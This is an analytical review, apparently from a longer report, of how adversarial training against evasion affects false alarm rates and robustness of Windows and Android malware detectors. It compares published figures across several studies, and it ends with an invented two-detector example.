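Even if the networks' ROC curves coincide at FPRs of 4% to 12%, they may diverge at lower ones. A fully robust detector must flag every benign program that contains all the features of some malware it detects, so its FPR can't be lower than the share of benign files that are such programs. If that share were 1%, its effect would be hard to notice in a detector that already flags 8% of benign files, but it would be ten times the limit if the maximum acceptable FPR were 0.1%.

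### What the extra false alarms bought

The evasion rate is the share of malicious test files that a network labels benign after an attack alters them. Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran every attack against every network and gave each attack full access to the network's parameters.

| Training | dFGSM attack | rFGSM attack | BGA attack | BCA attack | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
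| dFGSM | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Training with rFGSM reduced evasion from 99.7% to between 5.9% and 7.0% for three of the attacks, from 41.7% to 6.8% for BCA, and from 99.7% to 35.0% for the Grosse attack. Except under the Grosse attack, the network missed hardly any more malware than it did with no attack.

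An attacker who knows the network will choose whichever attack works best, so the highest number in each row matters most. By that measure, the dFGSM and BCA networks are almost as vulnerable as the ordinary one. The BGA network, which had the best clean performance in the study, misses 68.4% of malware under the most effective attack. Of the five methods, the one that gave the most protection also raised the FPR the most, but the others show no consistent trade-off. For example, the BCA network raised more false alarms than the BGA network and was much easier to evade.

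Whether this protection is worth 36,000 extra false alarms per million benign files depends on how much of the incoming malware is altered. If all 12,500 malicious files in the earlier example were altered with the Grosse attack, the ordinary network would catch about 38 of them and the rFGSM network about 8,100. If none were altered, the rFGSM network would catch the 300 extra files mentioned above.

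Evasion rates also depend on the threshold. The rFGSM network's figures are for an FPR of 11.8%. Raising the threshold to bring the FPR back to 8.2% would let more altered malware through, but how much more is unknown. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) ran one of its attacks at three thresholds, each set for a different FPR, when preparing altered malware for training, because a sample that gets past a detector at one threshold may be caught at another.

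### Does altered malware come to resemble benign files?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the higher false positive rate to altered malware resembling benign files. They say the false negative rate falls because robust training makes the network more confident about malware in regions where benign files used to dominate.

In a follow-up by the same group, *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) arranged training files and altered malware on a two-dimensional map, with similar vectors close together, and coloured each area by how confidently the network classified it as benign. On the ordinary network's map, most of the altered malware lay in areas classified as benign with high confidence. The more robust the network, the smaller those areas were. This offers some support for the idea that resistance to added features leaves less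 room for benign programs. But the maps compress 22,761 dimensions into a 50-by-50 grid, and Huang and colleagues did not count how many benign files lay in the areas that changed.

The amount of altered malware used in training does not predict the FPR. The BGA network was trained on about 3.5 distinct malware vectors in total for each original one, and its FPR stayed at 8.2%. The dFGSM network was trained on only 2.6 per original, and its FPR rose by 1.4 points. With BCA the ratio was about 1.0, no higher than in ordinary training, but the FPR still rose by 0.9 points. The position of the altered vectors may matter more than their number, and the researchers acknowledge that their count does not measure how close the vectors lie to benign files.

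The fall in the Grosse network's FPR is harder to explain, because that network also learned from malware with added benign features. The researchers argue that the Grosse attack raises the "benign" output without necessarily lowering the "malicious" one, so it may produce vectors that the network already recognises as malware. This can be right only if the attack uses the outputs before the network converts them into probabilities, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and raising one always lowers the other. The Grosse and BCA attacks had very different evasion rates on the ordinary network, 99.7% and 41.7%, which suggests that they were not following the same signal.

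A more direct test, which the study does not report, would be to check whether altered training malware lies unusually close to the benign files that only the rFGSM network flags. If it does not, a general shift towards classifying files as malicious would be the more likely cause.

The training recipe may also have contributed to the false alarms. Because the attacks altered all the malware in every batch, the network trained on an original malware sample only when the search found no more damaging version. In experiments with Android malware, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) found that the balance between robustness and accuracy depends on the ratio of altered to unaltered samples. A smaller share of altered samples might therefore have produced fewer false alarms on the Windows files, though probably with less protection against attacks.

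### Too many false alarms before any hardening

A vendor can't use the study to decide whether to deploy a robust detector, because even the ordinary network's FPR of 8.2% is 82 times the 0.1% maximum that Nguyen's operators would accept. The vendor would have to raise the threshold a long way before using any of the six networks, and the table gives no error rates at thresholds that high.

The balanced training data are partly responsible. A network trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious files, which flags any file with an estimated malware probability above 50%, suits a setting where half of all files are malware. With 80 benign files per malicious one, the same rule would require a probability of 80/81, or about 98.8%, on the network's original scale. If the bell-curve assumption held for such high scores, the ordinary network would catch about 68% of malware at a false-positive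 rate of 1% and 38% at 0.1%. These figures are guesses, because the assumption is least reliable for the rarest, highest-scoring benign files.

The test set is also too small to replace the guesses with measurements, because one benign file changes the measured FPR by 0.026 points.

The files may also be easier to classify than those a product encounters. The researchers labeled a file benign only if no engine flagged it, and malicious only if more than half did. This made the labels more reliable but excluded every program that a minority of engines flagged. Those programs are likely to include many of the unusual benign ones that cause false alarms in practice.

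### What later work measured

The 2018 paper became the basis for ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, a public contest held in 2019. Some entrants trained detectors on imported functions, and others tried to evade those detectors. Nine teams took part, and Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, including two of the 2018 researchers, reported the results. The organisers ranked detectors by their F1 against the strongest attack, and the published instructions include no limit on the FPR.

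That scoring penalizes false alarms only lightly. On a balanced test set, a program that flags every file has an F1 of 67%, whatever the attacker does. By the 2018 figures, it would rank behind only the rFGSM network, which would score about 74% under its strongest attack. None of the other hardened networks would reach 46%.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) used the same min-max training with dFGSM on 398 Android apps. The share of unaltered malware that the network missed fell from 11.7% to 2.7%, as it also fell on the Windows files. The paper gives no FPR for the hardened network, so the improvement may have come entirely from flagging more apps, both malicious and benign.

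Asadi and Varadharajan disguised each malware sample by adding one group of functions that often occur together in benign programs. With this attack, 78.24% of the malicious test files evaded their ordinary network, even though the attack used only the network's verdicts and not its parameters. They propose rebuilding the detector with such samples but did not do so. They doubt that adversarial training works well unless the added samples are chosen with an understanding of how the classifier decides.

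Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, showed that detectors based only on imports remain easy to evade. Their detector used 2,713 imported functions and caught 87.5% of unaltered malware. Adding 20 well-chosen imports to each sample reduced the detection rate to 30%, and adding 50 reduced it to 5%. Adding 20 random imports made almost no difference.

Dautartas and colleagues also tried the attack on real programs, whereas the 2018 evasion rates describe altered vectors. They rebuilt the import tables of ten malicious files, adding 50 functions to each, and submitted the files to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. They recommend training detectors on malware with added imports, but they do not measure how many more benign files such a detector would flag.

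## Android apps: eight detectors compared on two datasets

The 2018 Windows networks flagged about 8% of benign programs before any hardening, so they are a poor guide to detectors that must keep false positives low. Android studies are a better guide because their detectors can have an FPR below 1% before hardening.

### An early attempt that left the cost unmeasured

Grosse and colleagues tried to harden three of their Android networks, trained on the Drebin dataset with different proportions of malware. Before hardening, these networks flagged 1.3% to 4.0% of benign apps.

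For adversarial training, they altered only 20, 100 or 250 malware samples to fool a finished network, mixed them with benign apps, and trained the network on just one more batch. They plotted the share of unaltered malware that the retrained networks missed but gave no false positive rate, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. The benefit was small. With 100 altered samples, the share of detected malware that could be altered to evade one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to 79%. Even the drop is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives a starting figure of 63% for a network of the same design and training mix.

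Distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's output probabilities instead of the original labels, reduced evasion to 38.5% in the best case. But the distilled networks generally missed much more malware, and the false positive rate of the one whose training data was half malware rose from 4% to 6.4%. Because both error rates rose, changing the threshold could not undo the loss.

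### One network, eight detectors

*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compares eight detectors on two datasets. All eight are built around the same design, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The paper's version of the Drebin dataset combines the 5,560 original malicious apps with 42,333 newly collected benign ones. The other dataset, Malscan, has apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious.

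The detectors use the 10,000 most frequent binary features in the data. These record the permissions and hardware that an app requests, the kinds of message it responds to, and its calls to sensitive functions. The researchers left out features that an attacker can easily rename or disguise, such as the names of an app's packages and components.

One of the eight detectors is the ordinary network. Three others use adversarial training:

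- AT-rFGSM adapts the method that resisted attack best in the 2018 Windows study.
- AT-MaxMA runs three gradient attacks on each malware sample and trains on the most damaging result.
- PAD-SMA, the researchers' own method, chooses the best of three attacks at every step of the search. It also has a second network, an adversary detector, that looks for apps unlike the training data. If the main network calls an app benign but the adversary detector finds it suspicious, the system gives no verdict and leaves the app for further analysis.

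The remaining four, KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN, rely on different kinds of adversary detector and do little or nothing to harden the main network.

The results on unaltered apps, with the adversary detector switched off, were:

| Data and training | FPR | FNR | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, ordinary | 0.45% | 3.64% | 99.18% | 96.45% |
| Drebin, AT-rFGSM | 3.43% | 2.36% | 96.69% | 87.18% |
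| Drebin, AT-MaxMA | 3.11% | 1.73% | 97.05% | 88.46% |
| Drebin, PAD-SMA | 2.36% | 2.45% | 97.63% | 90.43% |
| Malscan, ordinary | 2.73% | 1.87% | 97.70% | 97.73% |
| Malscan, AT-rFGSM | 5.49% | 0.84% | 96.86% | 96.96% |
| Malscan, AT-MaxMA | 8.84% | 0.39% | 95.43% | 95.65% |
| Malscan, PAD-SMA | 8.58% | 0.42% | 95.54% | 95.75% |

All three kinds of adversarial training made the network miss less malware but flag more benign apps, as most of them did on Windows programs. The four detectors without a hardened main network had false positive rates within 0.9 percentage points of the ordinary rate on both datasets.

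### Fourteen more detections, 252 more false alarms

The Drebin test set held 1,100 malicious apps and about 8,467 benign ones, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Training | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,060 | 40 | 38 | 97% |
| AT-rFGSM | 1,074 | 26 | 290 | 79% |
| AT-MaxMA | 1,081 | 19 | 263 | 80% |
| PAD-SMA | 1,073 | 27 | 200 | 84% |

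AT-rFGSM caught 14 more malicious apps than the ordinary network and flagged 252 more benign ones, or 18 extra false alarms for each extra detection. The rise in false alarms is far too large to be chance, but the 14 extra detections are few enough that chance could account for some of them.

With adversarial training, PAD-SMA's accuracy on Drebin fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but its errors nearly tripled, from 78 to 227, and its false alarms rose fivefold. Li and colleagues describe the drawback as slightly lower accuracy.

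These few percentage points would matter to an operator. The ordinary network meets a false-positive limit of 1%, but all three hardened ones exceed it by a factor of two or three. None of the four comes near 0.1%. On the company network described earlier, with a million benign files and 12,500 malicious ones, switching from ordinary training to AT-rFGSM would add 29,800 false alarms and catch 160 more malicious files, assuming no attacker had altered them. Precision would fall from 73% to 26%.

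### Why F1 fell on Drebin and hardly moved on Malscan

AT-MaxMA raised the FPR by 2.7 points on Drebin and by 6.1 points on Malscan. Yet F1 fell by 8 points on Drebin and by only 2 on Malscan. The reason is the make-up of the test sets, as the formula for F1 in terms of counts makes clear:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Drebin has 7.7 benign test apps for each malicious one, so a one-point increase in FPR adds about 85 false alarms, a large number relative to its 1,100 malicious apps. The Malscan test set has 3,100 malicious apps and, judging by the published F1 scores, about 3,040 benign ones, so the same increase adds only about 30.

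If Malscan had the same proportion of malware as Drebin and the error rates stayed the same, AT-MaxMA would reduce F1 from about 90% to 74%. The small loss of F1 on Malscan is therefore not evidence that robust training did little harm there.

Li and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to training that alters only malware, and say imbalanced data make the problem worse. Imbalance explains the fall in F1, but its effect on the FPR is less clear. Adversarial training multiplied the FPR by five to eight on Drebin and by two to three on Malscan, the balanced dataset, but in two cases out of three the rise in percentage points was at least as large on Malscan.

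### Shifted thresholds and worse ranking

The researchers report no detection rates at a common FPR, but the rough bell-curve calculation used for the Windows networks can estimate how much of the change a new threshold would undo. The table compares each hardened network with the ordinary network, whose threshold has been lowered to give the same FPR.

| Data and training | FPR | FNR, hardened | FNR, ordinary (estimated) |
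|---|---|---|---|
| Malscan, AT-rFGSM | 5.49% | 0.84% | 0.8% |
| Malscan, AT-MaxMA | 8.84% | 0.39% | 0.4% |
| Malscan, PAD-SMA | 8.58% | 0.42% | 0.4% |
| Drebin, AT-rFGSM | 3.43% | 2.36% | 0.5% |
| Drebin, AT-MaxMA | 3.11% | 1.73% | 0.6% |
| Drebin, PAD-SMA | 2.36% | 2.45% | 0.8% |

On Malscan the match is nearly exact, so adversarial training may have affected clean performance mainly by shifting the operating point. If so, an operator could raise the threshold to bring the FPR most of the way back to its old level, but would lose some protection against attacks.

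On Drebin the hardened networks do worse than the estimate, which suggests that they also rank apps less well. If so, raising their thresholds to bring the FPR back to 0.45% would mean they detect roughly 88% to 91% of unaltered malware, compared with the ordinary network's 96%. Detection would then be five to eight points lower, even though accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 points.

The Drebin estimate is less reliable, however, because some malware may look benign to the network at any reasonable threshold, and the bell curves don't account for that. We know only that the ordinary network would miss at most 3.64% of malware at the higher FPRs. The hardened networks' error rates are all below 3.64%.

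### Training against removed features

Resistance to removed features may also contribute to the lower accuracy and extra false positives, because the attacks used to train all three hardened networks could remove some features as well as add them. For example, an attacker can often hide a function call through reflection, a Java mechanism that lets a program look up a function by name while it runs.

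When attackers can remove features, a robust detector has to flag more feature vectors. A benign app can then cause a false alarm even if it lacks some features of a detected malware sample, as long as the missing ones are calls that the attacker can hide.

PAD-SMA was even trained on feature vectors that no real app could produce. Hiding a call through reflection, for example, adds reflection calls that a detector can pick up, but the training attack did not have to include them. Li and colleagues accept that defending against these impossible vectors may reduce accuracy. They did not train a version against additions alone, so it is unknown how much of the performance loss comes from additions. Other researchers, using different models and training settings, have measured much smaller losses on Drebin features.

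The effect on accuracy and false positives also depends on how heavily the training penalises errors on altered malware. For AT-MaxMA, the researchers gave those errors a hundredth of the weight of errors on unaltered apps, because a larger weight had reduced accuracy on the test sets. Choosing the weight from test results can make the drop in accuracy on unaltered apps look smaller than it would be on new ones.

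### What the false alarms bought

Li and colleagues then attacked every detector using full knowledge of how it worked. If a detector had an adversary detector, an altered app had to get past that too. The table shows the share of altered malware that the detectors still caught under four of the attacks.

| Data and attack | Ordinary | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, Grosse | 0% | 48.0% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
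| Drebin, BCA | 0% | 47.7% | 87.6% | 93.0% |
| Drebin, iMaxMA | 0% | 43.4% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Drebin, Mimicry×30 | 10.0% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Malscan, Grosse | 0% | 9.1% | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| Malscan, BCA | 0% | 9.0% | 77.0% | 89.3% |
| Malscan, iMaxMA | 0% | 1.6% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| Malscan, Mimicry×30 | 7.0% | 39.9% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

The Grosse and BCA attacks only add features. iMaxMA repeatedly runs the three attacks used in AT-MaxMA, starting each round from the previous result. Mimicry×30 makes the malware resemble each of 30 benign apps in turn and uses a version that gets past the detector.

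On these results, PAD-SMA had the best trade-off on Drebin, with the lowest FPR of the three hardened detectors and the most robustness to each of the four attacks. AT-rFGSM did poorly on Malscan, where it doubled the FPR and caught only 1.6% of malware altered by iMaxMA. The four detectors that relied on an adversary detector kept their clean performance but gave almost no protection, since at least one attack on each dataset reduced each one's detection rate to 0% or close to it.

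Imitation of benign apps remained PAD-SMA's weak point. When the researchers retrained it on Drebin with ten times the weight on altered malware, detection under Mimicry×30 rose from 74.3% to 85.3%, but F1 on unaltered apps fell to 78.06%. They give no FPR for this version. If it still caught about 97% of unaltered malware, its FPR would be roughly 7%, which is between four and five points higher than before and about three times the earlier rate.

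They also rebuilt altered apps and submitted them to commercial scanners. PAD-SMA caught about as many as Microsoft's product, more than McAfee's and Symantec's, and fewer than Avira's and ESET's. The attacks targeted PAD-SMA, not the scanners, which makes its result more impressive. But the comparison leaves out false alarms. Malscan's benign apps are those that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged, so the scanners behind those labels had no false alarms on them by definition, while PAD-SMA flagged 8.58% of them.

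### A stronger attack on the same defences

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested the same eight kinds of detector on Malscan with a new attack called σ-binary and found the protection much weaker than the earlier tests had indicated.

Most gradient attacks end by rounding the altered vector, which can stop it from evading the detector. σ-binary searches for a solution with as few changes as possible. It then applies the changes one at a time, largest first, and stops as soon as the altered vector evades the detector. It also runs for up to 10,000 steps, whereas most of the gradient attacks in the earlier study ran for 100 to 500.

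Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tested the detectors on unaltered apps. The table gives each detector's false positive rate on those apps and the share of malware that evaded it when the attack could change at most 10 features, at most 50, or any number. The last column gives the median number of changes in successful attacks.

| Training | Clean FPR | Evasion, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | No limit | Median changes |
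|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

On clean Malscan data, adversarial training raises the FPR by 3.3 percentage points for AT-rFGSM and 6.5 for AT-MaxMA. PAD-SMA gives no verdict on some apps, so the increase in its FPR depends on how the operator handles them. If the operator sets them aside, the FPR is 7.86%, but someone has to examine the 4.56% of apps left without a verdict. If the operator treats them as malware, the FPR is 10.43%. The evasion rates also count apps without a verdict as caught, so 10.43% is the FPR to read alongside them.

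In the earlier study, PAD-SMA still caught 53.7% of Malscan malware under the most effective attack. Against σ-binary with no limit on changes, it caught 5.4%. The new attack method explains only part of this drop. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran a more carefully tuned version of an older attack, PGD-ℓ2, which evaded PAD-SMA in 79.9% of cases, compared with about 4% under Li and colleagues' settings. The two teams trained their networks separately, but a gap that large suggests that the earlier attacks were much weaker than what an attacker could achieve.

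Whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile therefore depends on how many features an attacker is willing to change. PAD-SMA would raise 73,000 more false alarms per million benign files than the ordinary detector. If attackers had altered all 12,500 malicious files on the company network, making at most 10 changes to each, PAD-SMA would catch about 7,300 more of them, or one for every 10 extra false alarms. With no limit on the number of changes, it would catch 680 more, or one for every 107.

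AT-MaxMA is a better choice than PAD-SMA against attacks that make few changes. It had a slightly lower FPR and let through fewer samples at both 10 and 50 changes. But an attacker has no obvious reason to stop at 50 changes.

Keeping the adversary detector secret would help PAD-SMA a great deal. When the attack ignored that detector, only 3.32% of the altered malware got past the whole system. An operator who relied on this would be assuming that attackers never learn of the detector or find a way to test their apps against it.

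Some of the successful attacks might also fail in practice, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered feature vectors and did not rebuild the apps. When Li and colleagues rebuilt 100 Drebin apps after their own attacks, between 65 and 68 ran properly, down from 80 before the changes. At that failure rate, most of the evasions would still work.

All these evasion rates apply to detectors that flag between 3% and 10% of benign apps. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% would have to raise the threshold, which would let more altered malware through. Neither team measured how much more.

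## When the measured cost is small: model type, features and training settings

Adversarial training lowered the F1 of Li and colleagues' networks on Drebin by six to nine points. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues hardened a neural network on similar features without lowering its F1, but some of their other models lost 20 points.

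Their main dataset has 135,708 benign Android apps and 15,765 malicious ones from 2016 to 2018, so about one app in ten is malware. A second dataset, with about 323,000 apps, has roughly the same proportion. They described the apps with two lists of binary features. The DREBIN list has 10,000 features. The RAMDA list has 379, which cover permissions, function calls and the messages that an app's components exchange.

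On each list they trained a neural network, a decision tree at most five levels deep, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which scores an app by a weighted sum of its features. They hardened these models with four attacks:

- PGD follows the gradient to the feature vectors that the model gets most confidently wrong.
- JSMA also uses the gradient, but its vectors mislead the model less.
- PK-Greedy knows the whole model and makes only changes that a working app can carry.
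- EvadeDroid also produces working apps, but sees only the model's verdicts.

PGD and JSMA change the feature vector directly, whether or not a real app could have the resulting features. The table gives F1, as a percentage, on unaltered apps from the main dataset. The attacks altered half of the malware in each pass through the training data and could change between 25 and 100 features per app. The table shows ranges for PGD and JSMA because the researchers ran them with two limits for each model.

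| Features and model | Ordinary | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy | EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, neural network | 88.9 | 88.9–89.7 | 88.8–89.0 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| DREBIN, linear SVM | 86.1 | 72.6–76.2 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| DREBIN, decision tree | 81.4 | 78.9–79.4 | 80.8–82.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| RAMDA, neural network | 82.8 | 81.5–81.7 | 81.3–81.5 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | 71.3 | 51.0–51.8 | 53.1–54.6 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
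| RAMDA, decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8–70.7 | 72.3–75.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 |

The type of model mattered most. PGD training with up to 100 changes lowered the SVM's score by 13.5 points on DREBIN, while the neural network stayed within 1.5 points of its original score on both lists. The neural network's apparent gain with EvadeDroid may be due to chance. The researchers noticed that training the same model twice with the same settings could produce different F1 scores, so they fixed the random starting values.

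### What the cheap training bought

Training on attacks that are feasible for real apps never lowered F1 by more than two points. Bostani and colleagues argue that PGD and JSMA fill the training data with malware vectors that no real app could have. Some of these vectors overlap with those of benign apps, so defending against them lowers the model's accuracy. But a weak training attack would also have little effect on F1, because it hardly changes the model.

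Robustness figures can help separate the two explanations. The researchers measured the share of altered malware that each hardened model caught, and corrected it for the limit on the attacker. Even an ordinary model catches some altered malware if the attacker may change only a few features, so they subtracted that part:

robustness = hardened model's detection − (ordinary model's detection, limited attack − ordinary model's detection, unlimited attack)

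Suppose a hardened model catches 80% of malware under a limited attack. An ordinary model catches 20% under the same attack and none when the attack has no limit. The training then improves detection under the limited attack by 60 percentage points.

By this measure, some of the training that barely lowered F1 gave almost no robustness. The SVM trained on EvadeDroid with DREBIN features lost 0.6 points of F1, and its robustness to PK-Greedy was 0.5%. The neural network trained on PK-Greedy reached 63.6% against that attack but 0.5% against EvadeDroid. Training the same network with JSMA gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.6% against EvadeDroid, with F1 within 0.1 points of its starting value. JSMA therefore gave the broadest protection on this list with no measured loss of F1, even though it isn't limited to changes that real apps can make.

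The RAMDA results fit the researchers' explanation better. EvadeDroid training gave the SVM 41.8% robustness to PK-Greedy and lowered its F1 by 0.1 points, whereas PGD training lowered it by about 20 points.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct check in *REPLICANT*. They hardened seven detectors that use 10,000 DREBIN features, with Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, a tenth of them malware. Their attacks transplant pieces of code from benign apps into malware, so they can only add features. One of the two attacks used in training, APG, comes from the same earlier work as PK-Greedy and picks whichever piece lowers the malware score most. The other, also called REPLICANT, learns by trial and error which pieces to add, and produces a wider variety of altered samples as it learns.

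The table gives F1 in the first month after the training period, and the share of malware that evaded each hardened detector under the more successful of the two attacks.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, APG training | Evasion | F1, REPLICANT training | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 80.7 | 100% | 73.7 | 10.1% |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 68.3 | 49.3% | 60.8 | 9.3% |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 84.0 | 77.4% | 81.8 | 3.7% |
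| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 81.3 | 13.6% | 80.1 | 17.2% |
| RAMDA classifier | 80.9 | 77.5 | 86.9% | 79.6 | 16.0% |
| HCC | 82.3 | 77.6 | 46.6% | 81.7 | 51.2% |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 71.3 | 86.4% | 65.9 | 8.8% |

SecSVM is a linear model designed to resist evasion, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The last four detectors are neural networks of different designs.

APG training lowered the linear SVM's F1 by only one point because it didn't make the detector any more robust, and every malware sample could still evade it. REPLICANT training cut evasion to about 10% but lowered F1 by eight points. Training against an attack that is feasible on real apps can therefore lower F1 considerably if it reduces evasion.

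The random forest and DeepDrebin are better evidence that a detector can be made robust with little loss of F1. With REPLICANT training, the forest lost 1.5 points of F1 and DeepDrebin lost none, and no more than about a sixth of malware evaded either of them. But DRMD, which is also a neural network, lost 11 points. A flexible model seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee a small loss.

The protection was also narrow. When McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on half of the code pieces, REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time using only that half and 91.3% of the time using the full set.

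They then followed the detectors for three years. Without retraining, average F1 was poor for both, at 26.7% for ordinary detectors and 29.5% for those with REPLICANT training. The researchers attribute the difference to the new malware variants in the training data. But if F1 declined mostly because the detectors missed malware, simply flagging more apps would also have raised it.

Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised the ordinary detectors' average to 49.8%. When each update also included freshly altered malware, the average was 49.0%, and evasion by an attacker with full access to the detector fell from 98.2% to 0.6%. The 0.8-point difference is very small for that much protection, but the attacker in this test did not adapt its initial strategy to the updates.

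### Why linear models lose more

A linear model applies the same weight to a feature in every app. An attacker who can add k features to a malware sample lowers its score most by choosing the ones with the most negative weights among those it lacks. Still detecting the sample requires shrinking those negative weights, increasing the weights of malicious features, or lowering the threshold. Each of these changes can also push benign apps over the threshold.

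Bostani and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. A linear model has only one flat boundary to move, so adjusting it for a new altered sample may undo an earlier adjustment. A neural network can bend its boundary around the altered samples and leave the rest of it in place.

In an invented example with three features, A, B and C, malicious apps have only A or only B, and benign apps have either none of the features or all three. An attacker may add one feature. A linear model can separate the unaltered apps with weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C, and a threshold of 0.5. But adding C to a malicious app lowers its score from 1 to −1, so the model classifies it as benign.

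No choice of weights fixes this. The model must give A a positive weight to flag an app with only A and pass an app with none of the features, and B needs a positive weight for the same reason. If the model also flags an app with A and C, adding B raises the score, so the model flags the benign apps with all three features too. A neural network can learn to flag only apps with one or two of the features, which classifies every app correctly and resists any single addition. The network would also fail if the attacker could add two features, because malware could then have the same feature vector as a benign app.

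The researchers also varied the limit on feature changes from 5 to 100 in steps of five. With PGD, the SVM generally lost more F1 as the limit rose, while the network's F1 hardly changed. Training with JSMA sharply lowered the SVM's F1 on RAMDA features at a limit of only five changes, and higher limits made little further difference. JSMA's samples did not become more misleading at higher limits, so the limit alone is a poor measure of how difficult the training samples are for the model.

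The researchers trained models on DREBIN features against PGD with up to 800 changes and found that raising the limit beyond about 90 brought little benefit and sometimes reduced robustness.

In another experiment they kept the limit at 50 and altered 20%, 60% or 100% of the malware. Altering a larger share made the SVM more robust but less accurate on unaltered apps, probably because more altered samples push the model harder to classify the region around benign apps as malicious. The network's F1 again barely changed.

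These experiments show how the cost varies with model type, limit and share, but they do not test why. Bostani and colleagues did not count the benign apps near the altered samples, or check whether the SVM stopped recognising samples it had learned earlier. Their two more direct tests were about robustness rather than this cost. In one, they measured how often a model's classification changes for random vectors close to a training sample, and found no consistent link with robustness. For example, when the limit rose from 50 to 55 changes, the decision tree's robustness fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, but this measure hardly changed. In the other, they found that well-protected networks had trained on many of the features that later attacks changed.

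A feature list as short as RAMDA's should also make altered malware end up with the same features as benign apps more often. But this overlap would affect the network too, and the network lost at most 1.5 points on this list, compared with 20 for the SVM.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the SVM was more robust than the network. After PGD training with 50 to 60 changes, the SVM's robustness to PK-Greedy was 75% to 78%, and the network's was 56% to 59%. Part of the SVM's loss may have come from gaining this extra robustness. The SVM may also have caught more altered malware simply by flagging more apps of every kind, and the F1 scores are not enough to rule this out.

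### A reported fall in false alarms

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training improved a detector from the security company McAfee on both clean files and malware, which seems to contradict the idea that robust training makes detectors less accurate. The detector's true negative rate, the share of clean files it passed, rose from 0.964 to 0.995 according to the paper's results table, or to 0.998 according to its text, so its FPR fell from 3.6% to 0.5% or 0.2%. Detection of unaltered malware rose from 88.3% to 88.8%, and detection of altered malware from 30.4% to 93.1%.

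The detector's input was the number of times a program called each of 491 Windows functions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than a set of binary features. An attacker could therefore change the input by repeating a call, which would not change a binary vector. When a security researcher added one call to a malicious program's source code, the detector's confidence that it was malware fell from 98.4% to 88.9%. Adding the same call eight times reduced it to zero.

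The training data also changed in more than one way. The original network had learned from millions of McAfee's own samples, while the test files came from VirusTotal. For adversarial training, the researchers added altered malware, some of the unaltered test malware, and a subset of clean samples to keep the classes balanced. They do not say where the clean samples came from. If those samples also came from VirusTotal, the network may have flagged fewer clean test files because it had been trained on similar ones.

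The network's small gain counts against that explanation. The network also learned from some of the test malware, but its detection of unaltered malware rose by only half a point. If familiarity with the new source helped a lot, we would expect the network to gain more too.

The test set may have changed along with the training set. The researchers removed duplicates and moved some files to training, and the number of clean test files fell from 16,154 to 5,090. They do not say which test set produced the original 3.6% FPR. If it was the larger one, removing groups of near-identical false alarms could have lowered the FPR without any improvement in the network.

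Huang, Verma and colleagues did not include a control that retrained the same network on the same added clean files and unaltered malware but without the altered samples. The added clean files are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the gain, and the fall in FPR is not evidence that adversarial training itself reduces false alarms.

The robustness figure also comes from a test that favoured the defence. The researchers generated the altered test samples with the same attack they used in training, designed them to fool a substitute network, and did not attack the hardened network directly.

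### Equal F1, different false alarms

Neither Bostani's nor McFadden's team reports false positive rates for the hardened detectors. A constant F1 might mean that both error rates stayed the same, or that a rise in one offset a fall in the other.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious apps and 9,000 benign ones, about the same mix as in both studies. Two invented detectors have these results:

| | Malware caught | False alarms | FPR | F1 |
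|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 804 | 5 | 0.06% | 88.9% |
| Detector 2 | 960 | 200 | 2.2% | 88.9% |

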